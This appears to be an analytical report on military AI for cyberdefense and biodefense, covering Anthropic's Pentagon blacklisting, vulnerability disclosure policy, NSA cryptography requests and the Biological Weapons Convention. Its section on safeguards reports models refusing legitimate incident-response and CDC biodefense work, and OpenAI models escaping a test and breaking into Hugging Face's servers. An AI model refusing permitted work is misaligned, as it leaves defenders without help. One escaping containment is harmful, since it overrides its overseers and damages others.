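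The rulings differ partly because the cases involve different laws. The law in the California case covers an adversary who may "subvert" a system, while the law in the Washington case covers a person who may "manipulate" it, which the appeals court held does not require malice. The courts also disagree about the reason for the designation. Lin found that it was retaliation for speech, whereas the appeals court attributed it to the failed contract talks, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

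The Pentagon's worry about future versions is harder to dismiss than its earlier claim about interference during an operation, because tests cannot find everything that a company may have trained into a model. However, the government conceded in California that Claude itself is no riskier than any other AI model that outsiders cannot inspect, leaving the question of whether the government could trust Anthropic.

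For now, the Pentagon may bar Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for it, but the California ruling still blocks the wider ban. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Relations with the White House have since improved. Amodei signed the Trump-sponsored AI accord, but the company stayed on the blacklist, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude di Anthropic non viene più usato dal Pentagono*.

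### What a purely defensive programme stands to lose

Neither of Anthropic's limits restricted ordinary cyberdefense or biodefense, and its policy for the Pentagon even allowed offensive cyber operations. A programme that only patched software or designed antibodies would still have lost Claude, because the designation applies to the supplier regardless of how the military uses the model.

Replacing a model is also slow. Hegseth allowed six months, but the Pentagon did not confirm until October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Michael said in September that Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, had switched to other models months earlier. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the department was still using it in October, MyJoyOnline reported. These accounts are hard to reconcile, but the move took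 more than seven months in either case. Maven had alternatives, but a cyberdefense team that had built its procedures around one model and had to drop it at once would be exposed until it had tested another.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that some contractors may also have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report it and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. For a company that maintains a ship's radar, that could mean checking the tools its own suppliers use.

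In October, 17 former national-security officials urged the appeals court to reconsider. They cited Mythos, which has advanced cyber abilities, as an example of what the government could lose by excluding Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also warned that AI companies may avoid adding safeguards if one the Pentagon dislikes can get them blacklisted. That would also concern defenders, because safeguards make it harder for attackers to use the same models.

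A second supplier reduces the danger of losing access. If each supplier has a 10% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, a programme that uses two has only a 1% chance of losing both, provided the causes are unrelated. But the causes may well be related, since a new rule on contract terms could exclude several companies at once. An open-weight fallback protects against that. The programme should also keep its instructions, test cases and records in a form that works with any model. All this costs money, because each model needs its own tests.

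### When safeguards block the defenders

Even a supplier on good terms with the military may provide a model that refuses legitimate work. AI companies train their models to decline dangerous requests, and some add filters that block such requests in real time. Neither safeguard can easily distinguish legitimate users from attackers. For example, an analyst who wants to know what a piece of malicious code does has to submit the same code as an attacker who wants to improve it.

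In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's responders wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, but the commercial models they tried blocked the work because it involved attack commands and code that exploits flaws. They then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours a job that usually takes days, according to Ondrejka.

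Even a low refusal rate can disrupt an AI agent's investigation, because an investigation involves many steps. If a safeguard wrongly blocks 5% of steps, the agent has only about an 8% chance of completing 50 steps without a block. At 1%, the chance is about 60%.

Biodefense has the same problem, because a scientist who wants to know which mutations would let a virus escape an antibody asks much the same question as someone who wants to make such a virus. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the CDC, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to resolve this, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the CDC was unhappy with the result. The appeals court nevertheless cited, in support of the Pentagon's case, refusals that Anthropic had since resolved.

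### Vetted access, stolen passwords and insiders

The usual proposal is vetted access, in which the company or the government checks who a defender is, then lifts some of the blocks for that person or organisation. Project Glasswing worked this way, and the executive order lets the government help choose the trusted partners for covered models. Claude Gov applies a similar idea to whole government agencies.

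Ondrejka would go further and give named defenders at federal agencies, infrastructure operators and cleared contractors full access to the strongest cyber tools. The system would log every action, and a major incident would trigger emergency admission for new users. He suggests measuring how long authorised defenders wait for access and how often models refuse approved work. Both would be easy to collect and would soon show whether a scheme helps.

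Ondrejka acknowledges that intruders will try to steal the credentials. If they steal one account in 200 each year, a scheme with 50 users has about a 22% chance of at least one theft in a year, and one with 5,000 users would average 25 thefts. Physical security keys make theft harder, and a stolen account does less harm if it works only on the employer's machines and for an approved project.

An insider who misuses a model already has valid credentials and an approved project. Logs may reveal the misuse, but only if somebody reads them, and usually only afterwards. Requiring a second person to approve the most dangerous requests would help more. No company monitors how people use an open-weight model, so a military that keeps one without safeguards as a fallback should log its use as strictly as that of a commercial model.

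Access to AI models should probably be narrower for biology than for cyberdefense. A stolen software flaw loses most of its value once defenders install the patch, but instructions for making a pathogen can stay dangerous for decades. Biologists can also usually wait a few days for checks, while someone responding to a break-in cannot. During an outbreak biologists cannot wait either, so agencies should vet biodefense scientists in advance, much as the Arctic Edge drill relied on a preselected panel.

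Narrow access also has a drawback. A drug-design researcher who contributed to Langlotz and colleagues argues for continuing to publish new biological design software, because a tool that only a few people have examined may fail when needed. The researcher accepts that publishing relies on the screening of DNA and protein orders, which is imperfect. A military programme could get some of the benefit more safely by letting outside scientists test its tools on harmless microbes and allowing only vetted staff to use them on dangerous ones.

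## When does military cyberdefense become cyber offence?

A military agency searches for software flaws in the same way for defence and offence, so whether the search counts as defence depends on what the agency does with the flaws it finds. An engineer who finds a flaw in a widely used email server learns both what to fix and how to break in. If the agency reports the flaw, the maker can patch it for everyone. If the agency keeps it secret, its hackers can read mail on foreign servers that have the flaw, but its own country's bases and hospitals stay exposed if they run the same software.

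### How easily each task converts

Other defensive tasks give an attacker less. The ratings in this table are judgments.

| Task | What an attacker gains from the same tool or skill | How easily it converts |
|---|---|---|
| Writing patches | Little, although a published patch can reveal the flaw it fixes | Hardly at all |
| Replacing old code with code proved correct | Almost nothing | Hardly at all |
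| Running decoys | Practice at recognising other people's decoys | A little |
| Detecting intrusions | A way to test malware until it no longer sets off the alarm | Partly |
| Hunting for intruders | Practice at searching a large network, which also helps a spy who is already inside one | Largely |
| Simulated attack | A system that can attack a real target | Almost completely |
| Finding vulnerabilities | A way into every system with the flaw | Completely |

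A thorough defensive programme accumulates weapons as a by-product. After a year of using AI to search for flaws, it may hold hundreds of working exploits that its engineers needed to confirm their findings. Only the programme's rules and its staff's restraint prevent the use of these exploits in attacks.

### Defence on other people's networks

US officials also count some operations on foreign networks as defence. The Pentagon's 2018 cyber strategy called this "defending forward", which means disrupting attackers at the source instead of waiting for them to reach US networks. Around that year's midterm elections, Cyber Command reportedly cut off the internet access of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that spread propaganda among American voters.

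Attackers may use one server against hundreds of victims, so shutting it down protects all of them, not just one military base, at least until the attackers rent another. But Cyber Command's hackers usually need to have broken into a server beforehand to shut it down on the day of an attack. An owner who discovers them before then cannot tell whether they came to watch, to stop an attack or to prepare one. The server may also belong to an innocent company in a third country.

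Permission is a more practical test of whether an operation is offensive than purpose is. In a hunt forward operation, a military team searches an ally's networks for intruders at the ally's invitation, so the operation is hard to mistake for an attack. An uninvited operation uses an attacker's methods and needs the same undisclosed software vulnerabilities, even when its aim is protective.

### Who decides whether to report a flaw

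The US government decides whether to disclose a software vulnerability or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which an "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome. The Obama administration set up the process, and the Trump administration published its charter in November 2017. Dark Reading (2017) reported that by then a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked top-secret NSA attack tools, and technology experts were demanding more openness.

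An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a review board. Its members include the CIA, the FBI, the White House budget office and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Justice, Energy and Commerce. The NSA runs the process as secretariat, according to Threatpost. The board considers how dangerous the flaw is and whether the government could use it, according to SiliconANGLE (2017). It also weighs the effects on companies and on relations with other countries. If the board votes for disclosure, the government tells the product's maker within seven business days when possible, according to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017). If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

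The White House charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, gives priority to the public's interest in cybersecurity, but it has exceptions. Sensitive operations and agreements with foreign partners or suppliers can restrict what the government may disclose. These exceptions could cover many flaws, because an agency that buys a security flaw from a broker may have promised to keep it secret.

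The charter requires the NSA to write an annual report, but outsiders learn little about the results. A public count for 2023 listed 39 disclosed flaws, ten of which the board had considered in earlier years. It did not give the number kept, so outsiders cannot tell what share was disclosed. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) also reports the policy analyst Andi Wilson's point that the process was "policy not law" and that any administration could easily change it.

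AI could find software flaws faster than the board can decide whether to disclose them. If a system finds 1,000 flaws a month and some agency wants to keep one in ten secret, the board would have to debate 100 cases every month. Rules that made disclosure automatic for most software would keep that number manageable.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing. It could take over a vulnerable machine without a password or anyone clicking a link. The NSA reportedly used it for more than five years. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, apparently after the agency warned the company, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April.

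In May 2017, the WannaCry program used EternalBlue to spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It locked files for ransom and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The United States blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, which combined EternalBlue with stolen passwords. They aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world, and a White House estimate put the damage at about $10 billion. When the charter came out that November, The Washington Times (2017) linked growing concern about hoarded flaws to such attacks.

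The patch had been available for two months before WannaCry, so slow patching was partly to blame. But if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, computer owners would have had years to install the patch. The leak also did more harm than if someone else had simply rediscovered the flaw, because it gave attackers a finished tool for exploiting it, along with many other tools from the same collection.

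### The case for keeping some flaws

Intelligence agencies argue that keeping a software flaw secret may be the only way to read a terrorist group's messages or learn about a foreign weapons programme. Michael Daniel, then the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, made this argument in 2014 and added that such intelligence can reveal more dangerous flaws that others are using. Keeping a flaw secret can therefore be partly defensive. Reporting a flaw also does not oblige Russia or China to report the flaws they find.

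According to SiliconANGLE, Daniel's successor, Rob Joyce, accepted that the government must guard the security flaws it keeps secret as carefully as the armed forces guard conventional weapons. This standard is hard to meet because the agency may not notice for months that an exploit has been stolen.

Even if a military keeps its knowledge of a flaw perfectly secure, someone else may find the same flaw. Reporting it protects people only if an attacker would otherwise have found or stolen it, so the case for reporting depends largely on how often that happens.

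### How long a secret flaw stays secret

Let *r* be the probability that others find an undisclosed flaw in a given year. If *r* stays constant, the chance that others still haven't found the flaw after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*.

| Yearly chance that others find it (*r*) | Still unknown after one year | Still unknown after five years | Average time until someone finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 94% | 73% | About 17 years |
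| 20% | 80% | 33% | 5 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 2 years |

The lowest published estimate, from Ablon and Bogart's 2017 RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, is that outsiders found about 5.7% of the zero-day flaws in a private collection within a year. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the chance of outsiders finding a flaw within the first 90 days was below 1%, and the average exploit lasted 6.9 years. On these figures, reporting any single flaw adds only modest protection.

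Other estimates are much higher. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the rate at 15% to 20% a year, using public records of flaws in browsers and other common software. Brown, from the exploit seller Exodus, said the average shelf life was closer to one year, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

RAND's numbers also fit the simple formula badly. A constant 5.7% would give an average life of more than 17 years, not the 6.9 RAND found, so the risk probably varies over a flaw's life. Ablon warned in slides presented at the Black Hat security conference that the length of the interval examined can change the rate significantly. The collection was small and may have been unusual. Nor can anyone tell from public records how often a foreign intelligence service finds the same flaw and keeps quiet, which should worry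 an army most.

All these estimates predate AI systems that can find thousands of flaws. AI almost certainly raises *r* for common software, because many people now search the same code, often with the same few models. If the software's maker finds a flaw the agency is keeping secret, the agency loses a tool but its own side becomes safer, whereas if an attacker finds it, the agency has left its own side open to a danger it knew about. AI also makes a lost exploit cheaper to replace, which weakens the case for hoarding exploits.

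The case for keeping a flaw secret is therefore becoming weak for ordinary software that everyone uses. It remains stronger for obscure equipment that only an adversary owns, since few outsiders examine that code and no American network depends on it. An agency could also estimate *r* itself by running each new model, without hints, on an isolated network against programs containing flaws the agency already knows and has kept secret. If the model finds a flaw in an afternoon, the agency should assume that others will soon find it too, and should report it.

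### One head for the NSA and Cyber Command

Since Cyber Command began work in 2010, its commander has also been the director of the NSA. The main advantage of this arrangement is that disputes between the two organisations can be settled quickly. For example, NSA analysts may be reading a foreign hacking group's messages on a server that Cyber Command wants to shut down. Shutting it down would protect the group's next victim but end the flow of intelligence. One leader can settle this in an hour, while two might have to take it to the defence secretary. Cyber Command also relies on the NSA's specialists and access to foreign networks, which would be expensive to replicate.

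But the arrangement leaves nobody of equal rank to argue the other side. The conflict is greater over flaws, because the NSA protects classified systems, gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign ones and runs the process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Its director also leads Cyber Command, which would use many of the secret flaws in attacks. A presidential review panel recommended separate leaders in 2013, but President Obama kept the joint post. In 2016 Congress barred a split until the Pentagon's leaders certify that it would not unacceptably weaken Cyber Command.

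AI gives the joint leader more influence. The NSA's director already sets the threshold for covered frontier models, and the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, although the June executive order created only a voluntary framework. He also considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models by attacking them. If he is right, the agency best able to judge whether a model is dangerous could also gain from using it first. Splitting the leadership would not remove that conflict, because the NSA would still both break and protect systems. Moving the VEP secretariat to a civilian office, such as the national cyber director's, would be a smaller and easier change.

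### The request to pause cryptography research

The NSA's two roles came into public view in December 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and the companies reported them to the government. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so no quick patch can fix them, and organisations have to move to different methods.

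The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, the New York Times reported (cited in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work, according to VandeHei.

In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

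Accounts differ on whether the research stopped. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic had held back such work since October, Google had nearly stopped in November and OpenAI had paused too. But AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) read the joint statement as confirming that tests continue. Both accounts could be true if the companies stopped looking for new attacks but still check what each model can do before releasing it.

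Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argued against slowing discovery in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She welcomed closer coordination with security agencies and care over what researchers disclose, but she opposed slowing the research itself because nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that. Open testing also shows which systems resist attack. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that a group of more than 20 cryptographers urged AI companies to share those results as well as the successful attacks.

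The rediscovery formula helps to weigh the two positions. The US and British authorities want organisations to finish moving to post-quantum methods by the start of 2031, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. If rivals have a 20% chance each year of finding the same weaknesses, the chance that the weaknesses stay secret for those four years is only 41%. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, and the chance of secrecy lasting those seven months or so is 88%. A pause may lower the odds of theft, but it cannot stop a rival's own research, so faster migration is the more dependable protection. Even faster migration comes too late for some messages, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted ones to read later.

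The NSA's conduct so far does not suggest that it wanted to keep the weaknesses for itself. On 2 December it publicly urged everyone to replace the affected methods, which should make its own eavesdropping harder. However, *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that public messages from the government and the technology industry seemed to conflict, which left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the danger.

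Reuters reported that the agency is also weighing stricter rules. Researchers who do sensitive code-breaking work might need security clearances, and the NSA would see significant findings first. This would help the NSA warn the owners of exposed systems sooner, but would also give its code-breakers a head start. A fixed deadline for telling those owners would limit that conflict.

### Does AI favour attack or defence?

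Cryptography favours the defender more than the rest of computer security does. Schneier (2026), in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, notes that adding one bit to a key takes the defender almost no extra work but doubles the attacker's work. Ordinary computer security has no such built-in advantage, and each new attack brings a new defence in a fast arms race. However, longer keys mainly defeat attackers who have to try every key, and AI may find mathematical shortcuts that can undo much of the benefit.

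More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Their letter was also hopeful, describing a "defenders' window" in which AI can fix weaknesses that have built up for years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Some signatories sell the tools they recommend, but defenders do have advantages. They have the source code and can search it for flaws before release, and one repair can protect every user.

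Attackers need only one flaw that the defenders missed. If a program has 100 flaws and its maker fixes 90, an attacker whose tool has a 20% chance of finding any given flaw still has an 89% chance of finding at least one of the remaining ten. If the maker fixes 99, the attacker's chance falls to 20%. Most of the protection therefore comes from fixing the last few flaws. The maker does better than this if both sides use similar models, because the attacker will then mostly find flaws that the maker has already fixed.

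AI will probably help defenders more than attackers in the long run when software makers test their products constantly and update them quickly. But a military also owns radars and ships whose software takes months to patch, and attackers are likely to keep the advantage against those systems for years.

### How a defensive build-up looks from abroad

Political scientists call it a "security dilemma" when one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they arm in response. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the danger is greatest when attack has the advantage and other states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Ben Buchanan applied the idea to hacking in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. States break into foreign networks partly to learn what attacks to expect, but the victim sees only an intruder who could do damage later.

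A large military programme for finding flaws fits this description well. China can see that the Pentagon is paying for one, but not how many of the flaws it finds are reported. Americans have the same worry about China, which since 2021 has required makers of network products to report flaws to a government ministry within 48 hours. If the NSA sees AI companies' findings first, Beijing will probably view that the same way.

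The security dilemma may be milder in cyberspace than with missiles. Governments already assume that rivals spy on them constantly, and no known intrusion has started a war. Some defensive work also protects the rival. When the NSA reports a flaw in Windows, Chinese users get the patch too. Patching, decoys and better monitoring at home threaten nobody, so a military can expand them without giving others much cause for alarm.

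Uninvited operations abroad and a growing stock of secret flaws are harder to justify as defence. If the programme published how many flaws it keeps secret each year and how many it reports, other governments would have some evidence of its purpose. They might not believe the figures, but they could check the number reported against public patches, since every reported flaw should eventually lead to one.

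## When does biodefense look like a weapons programme?

Biodefense has to stay within the Biological Weapons Convention, whereas no treaty stops a government from keeping software flaws secret. The convention, in force since 1975 and with 189 member states, bans biological weapons but permits protective work, without listing which germs or techniques are allowed. Whether a laboratory's work is legal therefore depends mostly on its purpose and on how much material the laboratory makes.

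### What the treaty bans

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans making or keeping germs and toxins of types or in quantities that "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" cannot justify. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to use germs or toxins for hostile purposes. An army may keep a small sample of anthrax to test a vaccine, for example, but it could not justify keeping a tonne for peaceful purposes. The treaty does not specify where the limit lies between those amounts.

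The Biological Weapons Convention does not mention research. Leitenberg writes in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* that a 1969 British draft would have banned research aimed at producing such weapons, but that American and Soviet diplomats left the word "research" out. When the US decided to give up biological weapons that same year, it still allowed research into their "offensive aspects" if defenders needed it.

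Outsiders have to judge intent. Leitenberg studied the problem in 1970 and concluded that people could perhaps tell offensive research from defensive, but mainly by relying on what they already believed about the country, which he admitted was circular. For example, the United States had been experimenting with anthrax since 1969, but in 2002 US officials accused Cuba of a limited offensive research effort, and some told reporters that Cuba was experimenting with anthrax.

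### Yearly reports instead of inspections

Unlike the treaty banning chemical weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention has no permanent body of inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia took both steps in 2022, claiming that US-funded laboratories in Ukraine were doing weapons work. Only China voted with Russia for an inquiry.

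Since 1987 members have instead exchanged yearly reports on subjects such as their secure laboratories, biodefense programmes and vaccine factories. The head of the treaty's support unit told a meeting in August 2025 that it had received a record 113 reports in 2024, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2025). About 60% of members had sent one that year, and by then 35 countries had never done so.

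About 65% of the 2025 reports were open only to other governments, which often don't read them. In a survey of about 60 of the national officials who handle the reports, 59% said they never or hardly ever looked at another country's, and 7% said they did so regularly. The forms have barely changed since 1991, long before anyone designed proteins with AI. A government can also leave a secret weapons programme out of its report, and the head of the unit reminded delegates that the reports are no substitute for verification.

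### Talks with five days left

Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a binding agreement that would have added inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. In 2022 the members set up a working group that put verification back on the agenda. The group failed to finish its report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), and held two more sessions in 2026.

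CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates to the BWC Working Group had agreed 93.5% of the text, formally or informally, by the end of August. They had five working days left, starting on 7 December 2026. The percentage overstates their progress, because the group works by consensus and the hardest points come last. Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States has questioned the words "legally-binding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). How freely biological materials and technology should cross borders is also deeply contested, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

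Even full agreement would not bring inspections, because the text on verification only sets out what later discussions might cover. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Countries will probably have to judge each other's biodefense without inspections for at least the next few years.

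### Three secret projects

The hardest work to judge is threat characterisation, in which researchers study what a dangerous agent can do so they can prepare defences against it. The case for it is that an army must test its vaccine against an altered strain to know whether its soldiers are protected, and must have seen a hidden germ factory to know what to look for.

Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001), in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, revealed three American projects that followed this reasoning:

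- **Clear Vision.** The CIA feared that a Soviet-designed germ bomb was for sale. It failed to buy one, so it built a partial copy without a fuse and tested how well it spread harmless material.
- **Bacchus.** Pentagon experts assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment that anyone could buy, and ran it with harmless germs.
- **Jefferson.** The Pentagon planned to recreate a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described, because it might defeat the vaccine that US troops were receiving.

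Government lawyers judged Clear Vision legal while it was under way, but officials argued about it again after the tests ended in 2000 and did not agree. They disagreed about the second part of Article I, which has no explicit exception for protective work. The CIA's lawyers held that a model bomb built for defence was legal because its purpose was not hostile. A State Department official replied that the ban on weapons covered even a partial bomb, whatever the reason for building it. Both readings are possible because "designed" for hostile purposes could refer to what the device is for or to what its builder intends.

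James Leonard, who led the US delegation that negotiated the treaty, called the secret research "foolish, but not illegal". He objected mainly to the secrecy. Miller and colleagues report that nobody had told the White House about the Nevada factory, so no one outside the Pentagon could weigh the three projects together. They also cite officials who said that the need to keep such work secret was a significant reason for rejecting the inspection agreement. The Pentagon's spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, denied this and said the agreement would have made biodefense very hard (Brugger 2001, *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*).

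### The case against studying threats

Threat characterisation can create the danger it is meant to prevent. A strain that defeats a vaccine is just as dangerous in a defensive laboratory as in an enemy's, and other countries can copy the work or use it to excuse their own. A European official told Brugger that the American projects would make it "much easier for others to claim" that their own work was legitimate biodefense, and that the United States would have been the first to object if another country had done the same.

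The three projects carried different risks. Clear Vision's copy of a bomb and Bacchus's secret factory could not infect anyone, but they look very much like preparations for war. Jefferson involved a real pathogen but had the clearest defensive use, since the Pentagon would have learned from a failed test that it needed to improve its vaccine. It also had a stronger justification than most such proposals because the strain apparently existed already, and copying a known threat adds less danger than creating one that has only been imagined.

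A reasonable rule would allow such an experiment only if its result could change a defensive decision and no harmless substitute would answer the question. If the Pentagon would develop a new vaccine whatever the test showed, it would not need to make the strain. Even under this rule, other countries could mistake the work for a weapons programme. Removing that risk would require openness about the work, which could also show an enemy where the vaccine fails.

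### The Soviet programme

Suspicion of biodefense has a good historical basis. The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes whose official purpose was to make vaccines and medicines for civilians, and some of the institutes did make them. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and Soviet officials insisted that it was defensive, as Miller and colleagues recount.

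In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. Western governments had suspected a weapons programme, but they learned its full extent only after insiders defected, beginning with the director of one institute in 1989.

The American projects of 2001 were tiny compared with the Soviet programme, and there is no evidence that they led to a weapon. The Soviet programme mass-produced germs and built the means to deliver them, neither of which is needed to test a vaccine. But an outsider who saw only one laboratory from each country would have had trouble telling them apart, because both had secure rooms, dangerous germs, military funding and an official explanation that the work was for vaccines.

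### Insiders and accidents

A purely defensive programme can still cause deaths. In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the Army institute USAMRIID. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors brought charges, so no court tested the evidence.

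Part of that evidence was a genetic match between the spores in the letters and a flask in Ivins's care. A National Academies committee reviewed the science in 2011 and found that the match did not prove where the spores came from. The committee did not examine the rest of the case, which included Ivins's unusual late hours in the laboratory, so its report does not clear him. The FBI had earlier pursued another scientist who had worked at the institute, and the government later paid him millions of dollars in a settlement. If the FBI was right about Ivins, a scientist in the US biodefense programme carried out the deadliest biological attack in the country's history.

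The danger from insiders grows with the number of people who have access. If each cleared worker has a one in 100,000 chance of misusing an agent in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 0.1% in a programme with 100 workers and almost 10% in a programme with 10,000. The true rate is unknown, but this added risk is why a large expansion of biodefense can make a country less safe.

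Accidents are more common than sabotage. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had been sending out anthrax samples containing live spores for years. Staff believed that radiation had killed the spores. The samples reached almost 200 laboratories, some abroad, though nobody is known to have fallen ill. The tests for live spores were unreliable, partly because they covered only a small part of each batch. If a batch contains ten live spores and staff test 5% of it, they have about a 60% chance of missing all ten.

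In July 2019 the CDC ordered USAMRIID to stop its research on the most dangerous agents. Inspectors had found problems with wastewater treatment and staff who did not follow safety procedures. The institute did not return to full operation until spring 2020. The CDC reported no escape, but Chinese officials later used the shutdown to suggest, without evidence, that COVID-19 had come from the institute. A safety lapse at a military laboratory can therefore give rivals material for accusations as well as endanger people.

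### What AI adds

AI affects this problem first through training data, because a model that predicts what a dangerous virus can do has to learn from data on dangerous viruses. Evo 2, a leading civilian model of genetic sequences, was deliberately trained without viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. A biodefense programme has good reason to include them and to add secret results from its own laboratories. The finished model could contain much of the knowledge gained from years of threat research, and an insider could steal the model file more easily than a vial of virus.

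AI also reduces what outsiders can observe. Soviet scientists needed buildings, fermenters and test ranges, and the Bacchus project was partly an attempt to learn what traces a small factory leaves. A threat study done entirely on computers needs only a few specialists and some time in a data centre, which may also do civilian work such as weather forecasting. The study cannot infect anybody, but a government with thousands of tested designs on file could move to production faster if it decided to. Until then, it would hold no suspicious quantity of anything.

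The other change is faster design. GUIDE, the Pentagon's drug-design project, proposes candidate drugs in batches, and a similar system could propose candidate threats. Suppose it proposed 1,000, of which ten would be dangerous. Analysts could not identify those ten without further work, and confirming them in a laboratory would mean creating ten new threats that perhaps no enemy had thought of. The justification for creating them would be much weaker than Jefferson's, because the threats would have originated within the programme.

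AI can also make biodefense safer. If a model predicts which changes to a virus would defeat an antibody, scientists can often check the prediction on harmless fragments without making the whole virus. A programme that uses computers to avoid dangerous experiments deserves more trust than one that uses them to choose more dangerous experiments to run. But both would use similar software, so observers could tell them apart only by what the laboratory did next.

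The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends independent review and audit logs for high-risk uses of AI, including biological design. Logs are particularly useful in biological design because they may be the only physical evidence that a study took place.

### Which US rules apply

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the rules on risky research. Updated rules from 2024 had been due to take effect on 6 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The White House missed the 120-day deadline, as Reason (2025) reported,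 and for more than a year it was unclear which of the older rules still applied.

The United States Government (2026) published the replacement, dated 20 July 2026. The policy bans federal funding for research that seeks certain results, or has a substantial risk of producing them, if serious harm to society could follow. These results include making an agent more harmful, easier to spread or resistant to vaccines. Research that only might have such a result can go ahead if an independent review body agrees that it falls outside the ban. The policy also covers the government's own laboratories, so it applies to USAMRIID.

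Reviews should normally take no more than 90 days. Agency heads can, after consulting the White House, ask for a review to be completed within 30 days if the work is critical to national security and its benefits exceed its risks. This speeds up the review but does not lift the ban. Still, the same government pays for the research, appoints the reviewers and decides what counts as critical. The review body must publish a yearly report but can omit anything that might compromise national security, an exemption that could cover most military cases.

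The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research does not ban computer-only work unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a government list of concern. The policy applies once a project plans to make or modify a dangerous agent using a computer-generated design. A White House group will monitor how AI and biology develop together, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban AI from hazardous projects.

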